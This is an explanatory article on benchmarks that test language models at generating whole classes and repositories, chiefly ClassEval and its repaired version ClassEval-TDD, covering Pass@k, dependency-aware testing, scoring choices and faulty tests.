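# Benchmarks for generating whole classes and repositories, and why interdependent methods are hard to evaluate

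## Why methods that depend on each other are harder to test

A code-generation benchmark measures how well a language model writes software by giving it a fixed set of programming tasks and running automatic tests on the code it writes. Most early benchmarks asked for one short function at a time. Since 2023, researchers have also built benchmarks that ask for a whole class (a group of functions that share stored data) or a whole repository (all the files of a software project). Models have usually scored lower on these, and the lower scores are hard to interpret. A standalone function can be judged by itself, but when functions call each other or share data, the code as a whole can fail even though each function looks right. Occasionally, the code works even though each function breaks a rule.

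### What a pass means for one function

The usual starting point is HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* by Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021). Each problem gives the function's name and inputs, a short description, and often an example or two. One asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. Each problem has an average of 7.7 tests, which call the function with chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The generated function passes if every output matches.

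A pass means only that the function gave the expected output on about eight inputs, so a function that fails on another input can still pass. One rough check on a test suite is its coverage, the share of statements or branches that the tests execute in the reference solution (the benchmark's own implementation). A branch is one of the paths a program can take at an "if". Du, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *ClassEval* that HumanEval's tests execute 98.8% of the statements in its reference solutions but only 83.2% of the branches.

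Running tests is still much better than comparing the model's text with the reference. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. On a common similarity measure, a sample that differed from the reference only in the name of a loop variable scored 58 out of 100, while a sample with a wrong number, 176 instead of 64, scored 77.

Models give different answers on repeated runs, so researchers draw several samples per task and report Pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k samples passes every test. If c of the n samples for a task are correct, then

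Pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Take five samples of which two are correct, and let k be 3. There are ten ways to pick three samples from five, and only one of them consists of the three wrong samples, so Pass@3 is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The tempting shortcut is to start from the success rate of 2/5 and compute 1 − 0.6³, which gives 0.784. That calculation lets the same wrong sample come up three times, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.4.

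A high Pass@k with a large k helps users only if they can tell which sample is correct. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. A user without tests gets a success rate much closer to the lower figure.

One HumanEval problem comes close to testing interdependent code. It has an encoder that cycles the characters of a text in groups of three and a decoder that must undo this. The prompt includes the finished encoder, so the model writes only the decoder. If the model had to write both, the encoder could cycle left or right, since the description does not specify a direction, and either would be correct as long as the decoder matched. A test of the encoder alone would have to require one direction and would fail correct solutions that used the other.

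### Classes, fields and dependencies

Classes are full of such pairs. Take an invented class, Ledger, that keeps the balance of one account:

```python
class Ledger:
    def __init__(self):
        self.total = 0    # balance in cents

    def deposit(self, dollars):
        """Add a whole number of dollars."""

    def balance(self):
        """Return the balance in dollars."""
```

A class is a template for making objects, each with its own data. An object stores its data in variables called fields, and Ledger has one field, total. A method is a function that belongs to a class and that a program calls on an object. The listing above is a skeleton that gives names, inputs and descriptions but leaves out the method bodies, which the model fills in. In the reference solution, deposit() adds 100 times the dollars to total, and balance() returns total divided by 100.

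Du and colleagues distinguish three kinds of dependency. A method has a field dependency if it uses a field, as deposit() and balance() both do. It has a method dependency if it calls another method in the class, and a library dependency if it needs an outside library. One method can have all three. Library dependencies cause the least trouble in testing because the library already exists and someone else has debugged it. With field and method dependencies, the model may have written both the method being tested and the code it depends on.

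*CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 100 most popular Java projects and the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub. More than 70% of the functions relied on something beyond the language and its standard library. Not all of them depend on neighbouring methods, though people often quote the result as if they did, because the count includes functions whose only dependency is a third-party package. HumanEval consists entirely of independent functions, which made up only about 30% of those in the projects.

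### Three ways for a Ledger to go wrong

Suppose a model writes a deposit() that adds dollars to total without converting them to cents, and a balance() that divides total by 100. After deposit(5), the balance is 0.05. A competent programmer might have written either method on its own. The comment in the skeleton establishes that deposit() is the wrong one. Without that comment, neither method could be singled out as wrong, because changing either one would fix the class. We will call this example the mixed-units Ledger.

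Now suppose both methods use dollars. deposit(5) adds 5 to total, and balance() returns total. Every output of this Ledger is right after any sequence of calls. But if a test calls deposit(5) and checks that total is 500, the class fails because total is 5.

The third Ledger has a small helper method, to_cents(), which deposit() calls to convert the amount. The model's deposit() is identical to the reference, but its to_cents() multiplies by 10 instead of 100. As a result, deposit(5) leaves 50 in the field, and a test of deposit() fails even though deposit() itself is correct.

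### How much of the code the model writes

How much of the code the model writes determines whether these things can happen in a benchmark. None of them can happen in HumanEval, where the model writes a standalone function.

The next step up is generating a single function inside a real repository. CoderEval has 230 such tasks in Python and 230 in Java. Its software replaces the original function with the generated one, then runs the project's tests that reach it, plus extra tests that the first author wrote to raise coverage. Yu and colleagues sort the tasks into six levels by how far a function's dependencies extend: nothing to import, the standard library, third-party packages, the same class, the same file, or other files of the project. In the Ledger example, the model would write deposit() after a human had already written balance(), which divides by 100. A deposit() that stores dollars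 would therefore be wrong, and the model couldn't produce the all-dollars Ledger because it writes only one of the two methods.

ChatGPT (the gpt-3.5-turbo model) passed 35.9% of CoderEval's standalone Python functions on one try, and 15.5% of those that depend on other code. In Java it passed 64.9% and 19.7%. The prompts contained only the function's name, inputs and description, so the model couldn't see the surrounding code and had to guess details such as whether a field holds cents. The gap therefore partly reflects missing information, not just the difficulty of writing dependent code.

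In REPOCOD, the benchmark of Liang and colleagues, the model also writes one function at a time, but with code from the project to read. The benchmark has 980 functions from 11 Python projects. Of these, 257 call code in other files, 316 call code only in the same file, and 407 do neither. To find the relevant tests for each function, Liang and colleagues replaced it with one that always fails, reran the whole test suite, and picked out the tests that went from passing to failing. A generated function has to pass all of these tests, over 300 on average. Of the ten models they tested in 2024, GPT-4o scored highest, at 27.4%, and every model did worst on the functions that call code in other files.

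Even here, the tasks differ in more than dependency. Reference solutions that call other files average 397 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 241 for self-contained ones, and their descriptions are about half as long. Writing more code from a shorter description would be harder even without dependencies. Better evidence that context itself matters comes from the functions that need other project code. GPT-4o passed 35.7% of these when the search tool had found all the needed code and 14.6% when it had found none.

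When the model writes a whole class, it writes both deposit() and balance(), so any of the three faulty Ledgers can occur. The same problem arises in a whole repository, with many more pieces. The model may also have to decide how to divide the code into files and what to name things, but the tests can reach the code only through names that the specification has fixed.

Fixing an issue in existing code is a different task from all of these, although people often call it "repository-level" too. The best-known benchmark for it, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), contains 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, each with the change developers made to resolve it. The model gets the text of the report and the complete codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. The developers' changes average 32.8 lines, in three functions and 1.7 files. For each report, at least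 one hidden test fails before the change and passes after it, and a median of 51 more check that everything else still works. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists many successors, including versions for other languages, for reports with images and for adding features.

SWE-bench tasks involve many dependencies, but the existing code already sets the conventions. Someone repairing a `Ledger` class can look up that `total` holds cents. Much of the early difficulty was in finding the right code to change. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues with an ordinary search tool and 4.8% when given exactly the files the developers had changed. It resolved 5.9% when Jimenez and colleagues also hid most of each file, leaving only the changed lines and 15 lines on either side. Writing a class from a skeleton requires little searching, but the model has to choose conventions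 and follow them consistently.

### Finding the fault

A test that calls deposit(5), then balance(), and expects 5 will fail on the mixed-units Ledger, but the failure does not show which method is wrong. The natural remedy is to test the methods separately. One test sets total to 500 directly, calls balance() and expects 5. Another calls deposit(5) and expects total to be 500. On the mixed-units Ledger, balance() passes and deposit() fails, which is the correct diagnosis. This is why Du and colleagues gave ClassEval tests of single methods as well as tests that call several in a row.

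Calling a method on its own in a test does not isolate it from a faulty helper. A test that calls only deposit() still runs to_cents(), because deposit() calls it. To show that deposit() is not at fault, the tester has to replace to_cents() with a substitute.

*JavaBench* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests generated classes in isolation in two ways, using four Java projects from a university course with 106 classes in total. Some of its tests use mocks, which are stand-in objects with prepared answers. It also swaps generated classes into the reference version of each project one at a time, so that any failure must come from the new class. With the best prompting method, five models averaged 70.9% Pass@1 on this measure. The average was 27.4% when *JavaBench* swapped in all the generated classes that a given test involves, and every model scored zero when it ran whole generated projects.

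The generated code is the same each time. Most of the fall from 70.9% to 27.4% happens at compilation, before any test runs. Of the projects with one swapped class, 72.3% compile, compared with 35.0% of those with several. Some of this gap is expected, because a single broken class is enough to stop compilation and a project with several swapped classes has more chances to contain one. The results show how much a score depends on what surrounds the generated code, but they do not prove that the classes conflict with each other.

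Swapping single methods has its own problem, because it penalises any consistent solution that differs internally from the reference. If the deposit() of the all-dollars Ledger is combined with the reference balance(), deposit(5) gives a balance of 0.05. If its balance() is combined with the reference deposit(), the balance is 500. Both methods fail, though they work together in their original class. Swapping whole classes, as Cao and colleagues did, is safer because each class keeps its own fields. The all-dollars Ledger would still pass as long as no other class reads total.

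### Which calls, in which order

HumanEval's functions keep no state between calls, so the order of the tests makes no difference. When Chen and colleagues gathered extra training problems from real projects, they ran each one several times to find and discard those that kept state from one run to the next. A benchmark for classes cannot discard problems for keeping state, because keeping state is the purpose of a class.

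Give the Ledger three more methods: withdraw(), undo(), which reverses the latest deposit or withdrawal, and clear(). With five methods there are 5³ = 125 sequences of three calls and 3,125 sequences of five, before anyone has chosen the amounts. Many are pointless (three calls to balance(), say), but nobody is going to write tests for the rest by hand either. Somebody has to select, and coverage is a poor guide to the selection. Consider this attempt:

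```python
def deposit(self, dollars):
    self.last = 100 * dollars
    self.total += self.last

def withdraw(self, dollars):
    self.total -= 100 * dollars

def undo(self):
    self.total -= self.last
```

The attempt's withdraw() omits a line from the reference solution that sets last to minus the amount. One test deposits 5, calls undo() and expects a balance of 0. Another deposits 5, withdraws 2 and expects 3. The attempt passes both. Together, the tests execute every line of deposit(), withdraw(), undo() and balance() in the reference solution, and since these methods contain no "if", branch coverage is complete too. But if a test deposits 5, withdraws 2 and then calls undo(), the balance should be 5, and the attempt gives −2 because undo() reverses the deposit instead of the withdrawal. Full coverage guarantees that the tests run each line at least once, but not that they run it after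 every relevant sequence of calls.

### Tests that fix internal details

The skeleton specifies cents, but whether it is fair to fail the Ledger that uses dollars throughout depends on what reads total. If another program reads it directly, for instance to print a statement, then the unit is part of the interface and the class is wrong. If nothing outside the class reads it, the test rejects working code over an internal detail.

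This is awkward because reading the field also revealed the fault in the mixed-units Ledger. To find out which method is wrong, a tester has to look inside the object and assume something about what should be there. That assumption is fair only if the specification mentions it, but a specification that mentions every such detail leaves the model very little to design.

The best evidence on how often real tests reject correct solutions comes from issue fixing. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them, with at least six engineers reviewing each. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details and so rejected correct solutions. One issue, from the code checker pylint, is a request for a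 diagram tool to take account of type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name doesn't appear in the issue, and a solution that gives the function any other name fails before any checks run.

The auditors had picked problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the 35.5% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 49 problems, about a tenth of the 500 if all the others are sound. These problems remained after screening, and a tenth is a lot when the leading models are a few points apart.

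Tests that require the internals of the reference solution are also easiest to pass for models that have seen that solution. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, edit_only, which the issue does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, and later audited that too. An automated review judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken, with overly strict tests again among the main causes. The best models' scores on the same tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so if the engineers are right, at least 14% of the tasks are both broken and solved.

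### All or nothing, or a share of the tests

The score also depends on how the test results are combined. The Ledger class with the incomplete withdraw() passes two of the three tests described above, so its test pass rate is 67%. Its class success score is zero, because that metric requires every test to pass.

Chen and colleagues chose not to report the share of tests passed. APPS, an earlier benchmark, had reported it only because full solutions were so rare that the strict score was mostly noise. Another reason to distrust the share for classes is that it reflects how many tests happen to run through a fault, which has little to do with how much of the code is wrong. The faulty to_cents() has one wrong number and fails nearly every test that makes a deposit, while the incomplete withdraw() lacks a whole line and fails one test in three. Code that does nothing can also earn a partial score.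 For example, a Ledger with empty methods and a balance() that always returns 0 passes the test that deposits 5 and undoes it.

Strict scoring errs in the opposite direction, getting harsher as the number of methods grows, even if no method depends on another. At the level of whole projects, it gave every model in JavaBench zero, so it could not rank them. Cao and colleagues compare the models' results with those of 282 undergraduates, who averaged 90.9 out of 100 on the same projects, and describe the students' evaluation as stricter. It was stricter in one respect, because the students' projects ran whole, without reference classes. But the 90.9 is an average share of tests passed. A student who failed one test in ten still earned about 90 points, but would have received zero under the rule applied to the models.

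## ClassEval: a hundred hand-written classes

ClassEval counts a class as correct only if it passes every test. Du and colleagues at Fudan University released it in August 2023 as the first benchmark to ask for complete classes. It contains 100 Python classes with 412 methods in total. The group wrote every description, test and reference solution by hand so that no model could have been trained on them. This took about 500 person-hours, which is why they stopped at 100 classes. The solutions have been public since the release, so later models may have been trained on them.

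### Choosing the tasks

The ideas for the classes came from older benchmarks, topics in the Python Package Index (the public catalogue of Python libraries) and brainstorming. Of the 100 classes, 27 are management systems, such as student registration or cinema booking, and 26 check or convert data formats. The rest cover mathematics (16), games (10), files (9), databases (7) and text processing (5).

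Du and colleagues left networking, graphical interfaces, data visualisation, system programming and concurrent programs out of ClassEval. Such code often needs other classes around it, or produces results that a test cannot easily compare with an expected value. Leaving it out made the benchmark practical but also removed some of the hardest cases of dependency. In a concurrent program, for example, two methods can change the same field at the same moment, and the resulting bug may appear in one run out of a thousand.

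The tasks also had to suit the models of 2023. In the revised 2024 paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Class-Level Code Generation*, Du, Liu and colleagues describe the brainstormed tasks as rich in dependencies but "not excessively complex to exceed the model's capabilities".

### What the skeleton decides in advance

Five people with an average of three years' Python experience produced the skeletons. Four worked in pairs, one partner writing and the other checking, and the fifth settled disagreements. Every skeleton gives the class's name and purpose, and each method's name, inputs and description. It can also include the libraries to import, worked examples, and a constructor, the method that sets up a new object.

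One of the classes simulates a vending machine. Its constructor creates two fields, inventory and balance. In the skeleton's example for the method purchase_item(), the machine starts with ten Cokes at 1.25 each and a balance of 1.25. Calling purchase_item('Coke') returns the remaining balance, 0.0, and leaves nine Cokes in inventory.

The rules for writing skeletons make testing easier, most of them by making a decision for the model. The clearest example is that the skeleton supplies any constructor in full, including the fields, their starting values and a description of what they mean. A tester can then put an object into any state by writing to its fields, but the model doesn't have to decide what to store or in what form, such as whether the Ledger holds dollars or cents. Such decisions are a large part of designing a class. The constructor also may not call other methods, because a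 single faulty method could then prevent the program from creating the object, and every test would fail.

Method inputs are supposed to be simple values such as numbers and text, although the authors applied this rule loosely (one method takes a whole web request as a dictionary, Python's structure for labelled data). Simple inputs let a tester write each test case in a line or two. In real programs, methods often receive other objects and have to call those objects' methods correctly, but few methods in ClassEval do this.

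Methods should also return a value whenever possible, using True or False to report success or failure, and the skeleton specifies any errors they must raise. In a bank account class, for example, depositing a negative amount must raise an error with the exact message "Invalid amount". The tests can then compare these values and errors with the expected ones. Real methods often return nothing and only change a field, and their descriptions are rarely so exact.

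Finally, ClassEval avoids operations that are hard to verify, such as closing a database connection, and moves repeated work into separate helper methods. The helpers create dependencies and give testers smaller pieces to check. They also mean that someone has divided up the work before the model starts, so the model fills in about four method bodies according to a plan.

### How much the methods depend on each other

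Of the 412 methods, 269 use a field (65.3%, though the paper reports 65.5%), 107 (26.0%) need another method of the class, 89 (21.7%) need an outside library, and 58 (14.1%) depend on nothing. The categories overlap. Since 314 methods use a field or another method, 62 use both, and 45 call another method without using a field themselves.

The average class has 45.7 lines, four times the length of a HumanEval solution. With about four methods per class, each method averages roughly 11 lines, no longer than a HumanEval function.

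Some of the classes are less interconnected than the field count suggests. The dataset for *Code Summarization Beyond Function Level* splits the reference solutions into single methods, which makes them easy to inspect. One class, AreaCalculator, stores a radius and has separate methods for the areas of a circle, sphere, cylinder and sector. All four read the radius and none changes it, so the field acts as one more input. A fifth method, for the area of a ring, takes both radii as inputs and uses no field. AreaCalculator therefore comes close to being a mere collection of separate functions, which Du and colleagues set out to avoid.

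By contrast, the methods of AssessmentSystem, which keeps student records, depend on each other. add_student() creates a record, add_course_score() writes marks into it, get_gpa() averages them, and get_top_student() calls get_gpa() for each student. If add_course_score() stored the marks in the wrong place, the later methods would fail too. Both classes count toward the 65.5% in the same way, so the figure doesn't show how many of the tasks require real coordination between methods.

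### How the tests work

The people who wrote the skeletons also wrote the tests. Four other programmers then wrote the reference solutions, ran the tests on them and fixed any bugs. Having new people read each description was a sensible precaution, but they could also see the tests, so they could satisfy requirements that were missing from the skeleton, which is all a model sees. Later users found faulty tasks.

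Each method was meant to have at least five tests of its own. A method-level test of purchase_item() goes as follows:

1. Create a vending machine and write ten Cokes at 1.25 into inventory and 1.25 into balance.
2. Call purchase_item('Coke') and check that it returns 0.0.
3. Check that inventory now holds nine Cokes.

Another test tries to buy a pizza, which the machine does not stock, and checks that the method returns False and leaves the inventory unchanged. A HumanEval test would check only the return value. Checking the inventory field as well catches a method that returns the right amount but does not reduce the stock. It also fails any class that stores its stock in another form, which is fair here because the skeleton shows the form.

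The class-level test for the same machine runs a longer sequence. It inserts 1.25, buys a Coke, adds ten more Cokes and displays the stock, which should be 19. The test checks the result after every step, and Python's test framework stops at the first check that fails, which gives some idea of where the problem started.

A machine that returned 0.0 after a sale but left the customer's 1.25 in balance would still pass all three tests, because none of them checks balance after the purchase or whether the same money can buy a second Coke. The rules for class-level tests required only different combinations of methods, with every method appearing at least once.

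The paper reports an average of 33.1 tests per class and 8.0 per method, apparently the same total divided in two ways, since classes average 4.12 methods. The released files contain only 2,196 test functions, or about 22 per class, so the 33.1 is probably a count of smaller units, such as individual checks. If every method has its five tests, those account for 2,060 of the functions, which leaves at most 136 for class-level sequences, or about 1.4 per class.

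ClassEval's tests execute 99.7% of the statements in the reference solutions and 98.2% of the branches. The branch figure is 15 points higher than for HumanEval's tests. The revised paper adds a more demanding measure, mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to the reference solution, such as turning a plus into a minus, and measures the share of altered versions that fail a test. Du and colleagues report 83.7% for ClassEval and 82.3% for HumanEval. The 1.4-point gain, which they present as further evidence of stronger tests, is small next to the 15-point gain in branch coverage. About one in six altered versions passed every test, although some of those may have behaved exactly like the original.

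### Can a fault in one method fail another?

According to Du and colleagues, method-level tests check each method "without being impacted by the incorrect implementation of other methods". This is true of purchase_item(), because its tests put money into the machine by writing to balance and so don't depend on insert_coin(). But a method that calls a helper, as deposit() calls to_cents() in the Ledger, can still fail its tests because the helper is faulty, unless the tester replaces the helper with a stub (a stand-in like JavaBench's mocks).

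The relevant released tests don't use stubs. In the class ArrangementCalculator, the method count() returns the number of ways to arrange m items chosen from n. The reference solution calls a helper, factorial(), and divides n! by (n − m)!. One test checks that count(5, 3) returns 60, which is 120 divided by 2. Suppose a model writes count() exactly as in the reference, but the loop in its factorial() stops one number too early. Then factorial(5) returns 24 and factorial(2) returns 1, so count(5, 3) returns 24 and the test fails, even though count() itself is correct.

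The same thing can happen in AccessGatewayFilter, a class that decides whether to let a web request through. Its filter() method calls is_start_with() to check whether the address begins with "/api" or "/login", and lets the request through if it does. One test of filter() uses the address /api/data and includes no user details. If is_start_with() wrongly returns False, filter() goes on to look for the user, finds nothing, and the test fails.

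At least one test also breaks the simpler rule that a method-level test should call only the method it tests. The first test of parse_arguments(), in a class that reads command-line options, starts by calling add_argument() to register an option. If add_argument() crashes, the test ends before parse_arguments() runs.

So the claim holds for most methods, but not for the roughly one quarter (107) that call another method in the reference solution. Isolation would have been most informative for those methods.

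Stubs would have caused a different problem. A stub for factorial() might return only the two values the reference solution needs, 120 for 5 and 2 for 2. A count() that multiplies 5 × 4 × 3 without calling the helper would still pass. But a model could also count the ways to choose 3 items and multiply by 3!, which is correct but needs factorial(3), and the stub has no value for 3. To isolate a method, the tester has to guess how the model will use the helper, so leaving the stubs out was reasonable. Without them, however, the method score is the share of methods that work inside the model's own class, and some methods fail because of errors in other methods they call. Class success is unaffected, because a class with a broken factorial() should fail anyway.

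### Three ways to ask for a class

Du and colleagues had the models write each class in three ways.

- **Holistic generation**: the model receives the whole skeleton and writes the entire class at once.
- **Incremental generation**: the model writes one method at a time and sees the methods it has already written.
- **Compositional generation**: the model writes one method at a time and sees the names and inputs of the other methods, but none of their code. A program then assembles the results into a class.

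The strategies expose a model to different mistakes. In compositional generation, only the skeleton keeps the methods consistent. Without the comment about cents, separate requests could easily produce the mixed-units Ledger. Incremental generation lets the model match its earlier choices, but it also passes on earlier errors, so a model that has written a faulty deposit() may build the rest of the class around it.

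The order of the methods matters too. The incremental prompt that Du and colleagues print contains the finished methods and the description of the next one, but not the descriptions of later methods. In ArrangementCalculator, factorial() comes last, so the prompt for count() would not mention this helper, and it would make sense for the model to write the calculation into count() instead.

### The scores in 2023

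The study tested 11 models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which were accessed in July 2023. The table shows seven of them, each using its best strategy and giving one answer per task. A method passes if it passes its method-level tests, and a class passes only if it passes all of its tests.

| Model | HumanEval functions | ClassEval methods | ClassEval classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 37.0% |
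| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| WizardCoder | 59.8% | 35.5% | 11.0% |
| Instruct-StarCoder | 34.1% | 23.4% | 10.0% |
| InCoder | 15.9% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
| SantaCoder | 14.6% | 27.3% | 10.0% |
| PolyCoder | 6.1% | 14.6% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 did best on both benchmarks, but it completed only 37 of the 100 classes. Strict scoring accounts for part of the fall from 62.5% to 37.0%, so the gap alone does not show poor coordination.

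GPT-4's fall from 85.4% to 62.5% seems more informative, because it compares single functions with single methods of about the same length. Du and colleagues suggest that code is harder to write when it depends on its surroundings. But in their own results, SantaCoder, InCoder and PolyCoder did better on ClassEval's methods than on HumanEval, and SantaCoder nearly doubled its score, although the paper states that every model did worse. Perhaps the constructor and examples gave weaker models something to copy. The comparison is also rough, because Du and colleagues took the HumanEval scores from another paper instead of rerunning the benchmark.

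The rankings changed as well. On HumanEval, WizardCoder scored four times as high as SantaCoder, but it completed only one more class out of a hundred. Du and colleagues conclude that skill with single functions does not predict skill with classes. This conclusion has some merit, but chance alone can easily move a score of 10% by three points, which is more than the gap between the two models. When the models had five attempts at each class, WizardCoder solved 23.0% at least once and SantaCoder 10.0%, which restores much of WizardCoder's lead. GPT-4 gained much less from extra attempts, rising from 37.6% with one sample to 42.0% with five.

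### Which strategy suited which model

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did best when they wrote the whole class at once (holistic generation). With five attempts, GPT-4's class success rate was 6 to 9 points higher with this strategy than with the others, and GPT-3.5's was 4 to 14 points higher. The other models generally did better writing one method at a time. With incremental rather than holistic generation, CodeGeeX got 9 more classes right and SantaCoder got 7 more, and their shares of correct methods rose by 27.9 and 19.2 points, respectively.

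Du and colleagues suspect that the weaker models could not make good use of long inputs. That is possible, but the text of a skeleton averages only 259 tokens, and every model in the study had room for 2,048. The prompt is a simpler explanation for CodeGeeX and SantaCoder. These models were not trained to follow instructions, so the holistic prompt was only the skeleton, with no request to complete it. Du and colleagues warn in the revised paper that a model may respond to such a prompt by writing only the last method. If that happened, incremental generation helped mainly because the models were prompted for each method separately, and the result has little to do with long inputs or dependencies.

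Showing models the earlier methods in a class had mixed effects. CodeGeeX, SantaCoder, InCoder and Instruct-CodeGen did better with incremental generation, which includes those methods, than with compositional generation, which leaves them out. WizardCoder and Instruct-StarCoder did better with compositional generation. Du and colleagues suggest that training had adapted these two models to small, separate instructions, but they did not test this.

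### What went wrong in the failed classes

Du and colleagues sorted the error messages from all the models and found that AttributeError was the most common, at 51.6%. Python raises it when a program tries to use a field or method that an object does not have. TypeError, which results from using the wrong kind of value or the wrong number of inputs, was second at 31.9%. The researchers interpret these errors as a sign that the models had difficulty with the constraints of the surrounding code.

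The seven error types in the breakdown add up to 99.9%, however, and they do not include AssertionError, which Python's test framework raises when a result differs from the expected one. The breakdown therefore covers crashes and leaves out classes that ran normally but gave wrong answers, as the mixed-units Ledger would. An AttributeError also doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood a dependency. If the model leaves out a method, any test that calls it will produce the same error.

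In one crash, a model did misuse a field. A class that judges people's weight stores its healthy ranges in a list of two dictionaries, the first for men and the second for women. The constructor in the skeleton showed this layout, but GPT-3.5 wrote a method that always used the first dictionary, so looking up "female" raised a KeyError. KeyErrors made up only 1.8% of the total.

### Counting dependencies

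Du and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models used the fields and helper methods available to them. For this they defined a measure called DEP. For method dependencies it is

DEP(M) = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)

where Sᵢ is the number of other methods that method i calls in the reference solution, and Gᵢ is the number it calls in the generated code. DEP(F) does the same for fields. The revised paper makes clear that Gᵢ includes only dependencies that also appear in the reference, and that repeated calls count once. The result therefore lies between 0 and 1.

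The reference solution of ArrangementCalculator has three method dependencies: count() calls factorial(), count_all() calls count(), and select_all() calls select(). If a model keeps the last two calls but has count() compute count(5, 3) directly as 5 × 4 × 3, its class is correct but its DEP(M) is 2/3. If count() calls factorial() but wrongly divides n! by m!, count(5, 3) returns 20 instead of 60, yet DEP(M) is 1 because all three calls are present. DEP(M) measures how closely the code follows the reference's organisation. It does not measure whether a different organisation works or whether the code uses a helper correctly.

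This weakens one of the study's main findings. Every model had a higher DEP for fields than for methods, and the authors infer that using fields may be much easier than calling methods. But fields are also harder to avoid. purchase_item() can't reduce the stock without using inventory, whereas a model can replace almost any helper call with a few lines of code that do the same job. A lower DEP(M) may only mean that the models had more freedom to avoid calling methods. The exception is where the skeleton names the helper, as in AssessmentSystem, where the description of get_top_student() includes an instruction to use get_gpa().

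A second comparison, based on test results, found that every model did best on methods that call no other method in the reference solution. Averaged over the models, 27.7% of the methods with one such call were correct, and 27.6% of those with two. Because the tests don't replace helpers with stubs, a correct caller can fail when its helper is wrong. If a model gets 60% of callers and 60% of helpers right, and the errors are unrelated, only 36% of the callers will pass. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a second helper should then have lowered the scores further, and it hardly did.

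ClassEval also tested a prompt telling GPT-3.5 to pay special attention to field and method dependencies. The model's class success rose from 26.0% to 29.0%, a gain of three classes. It had already averaged 29.6% over five samples with the original prompts, so this may not be an improvement.

### Later uses of the classes

Model scores have risen a great deal since 2023. *OpenClassGen* (2025) cites later work in which models reached 84% to 89% correctness on synthetic benchmarks, whose tasks researchers wrote for testing. Those figures may not be the share of whole classes that were correct. Holistic generation, which suited only two of the original 11 models, has become a natural default. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) uses it on ClassEval, partly because newer models handle long inputs better.

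*ClassEval-T* (2024) uses 94 of the classes to test translation between programming languages. Writing the Java and C++ versions with matching tests took 360 person-hours, according to the programme of the software-testing conference ISSTA (2025). A model that translates a class starts from a finished one, which already shows how the methods fit together.

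## ClassEval-TDD: what happened when the tests were repaired

Some of ClassEval's tests fail correct code. The class CalendarUtil keeps a list of events, and its method get_upcoming_events() returns those that start after the current moment. The test supplies an event on 2 January 2024 and expects the method to return it. A correct method passed this test when the benchmark came out in August 2023. Since January 2024, a correct method leaves the event out and fails, and under strict scoring the whole class fails too.

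In *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) catalogued faults in ClassEval and published a repaired version, ClassEval-TDD. (This is a different Liang from the one behind REPOCOD.) TDD stands for test-driven development, the practice of writing a test first and then the code that passes it. Running the same models on both versions gives an estimate of how much the faults in the original benchmark lowered scores.

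### Faults in the descriptions, the tests and the surroundings

Liang and colleagues sort the faults into three groups: specifications, tests, and reliance on things outside the class, such as files, the clock or random numbers. Their appendix lists 43 kinds of fault. Some are cosmetic, such as inconsistent verb tenses, while others make a task impossible. The appendix doesn't give the number of classes that each kind affects, so readers can't tell from the list how much damage the faults did.

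A specification fault leaves the model without something it needs to pass the tests. Some descriptions omit a necessary condition, and others give the wrong type for an input. In one task, a worked example calls a method that the skeleton does not contain. CalendarUtil has a milder problem. Its description doesn't say what the event dictionaries must contain, so the model has to infer keys such as start_time from the examples.

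Faulty tests can raise or lower scores. In AreaCalculator, a test named for the area of a sphere calls the method for the area of a circle. A correct sphere method therefore fails the test if the model got the circle wrong, and a faulty one passes if the model got the circle right. Some methods had no tests of their own and some classes had no class-level tests, although the rules for building ClassEval called for both.

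The third group includes tests that do not clean up after themselves. For example, one test might create a file, check its contents and then delete it, while the next test requires that the file not exist. If the check fails, the first test stops before deleting the file, and the next test can then fail even if the method it tests is correct. Other tests depend on a particular computer. One test for the class IpUtil looks up the name of the machine at the address 0.0.0.0 and requires it to be "LAPTOP-2CS86KUM", apparently the name of the test writer's computer.

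Impossible tests are fairly rare, however. On current versions of Python and the numerical library NumPy, the reference solutions pass all their tests in 96 of the 100 classes. So most of the classes that models failed could be passed, at least by someone who knew exactly what the tests required.

Inspect Evals, a UK government library of tests for language models, still uses the original dataset that Du and colleagues released.

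### What the repairs changed

Liang and colleagues corrected the types and names in the descriptions, added missing conditions, and made the skeletons match the reference solutions. The new descriptions list the keys that a dictionary argument must contain and cover each kind of result a method can return.

ClassEval-TDD also has rewritten hidden tests, which use temporary files, fixed dates and fixed random seeds (starting values that make a program draw the same "random" numbers every time). Each method-level test now calls only the method it tests. This fixes cases like the test of parse_arguments() that began by calling add_argument(), but a correct deposit() can still fail if it calls a faulty to_cents(). The new hidden tests execute every line of the reference solutions.

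Finally, Liang and colleagues wrote a second set of tests for the model to see while it works. Most methods have four of these visible tests, and simple methods have one or two. On average, they cover 98.7% of the reference solution.

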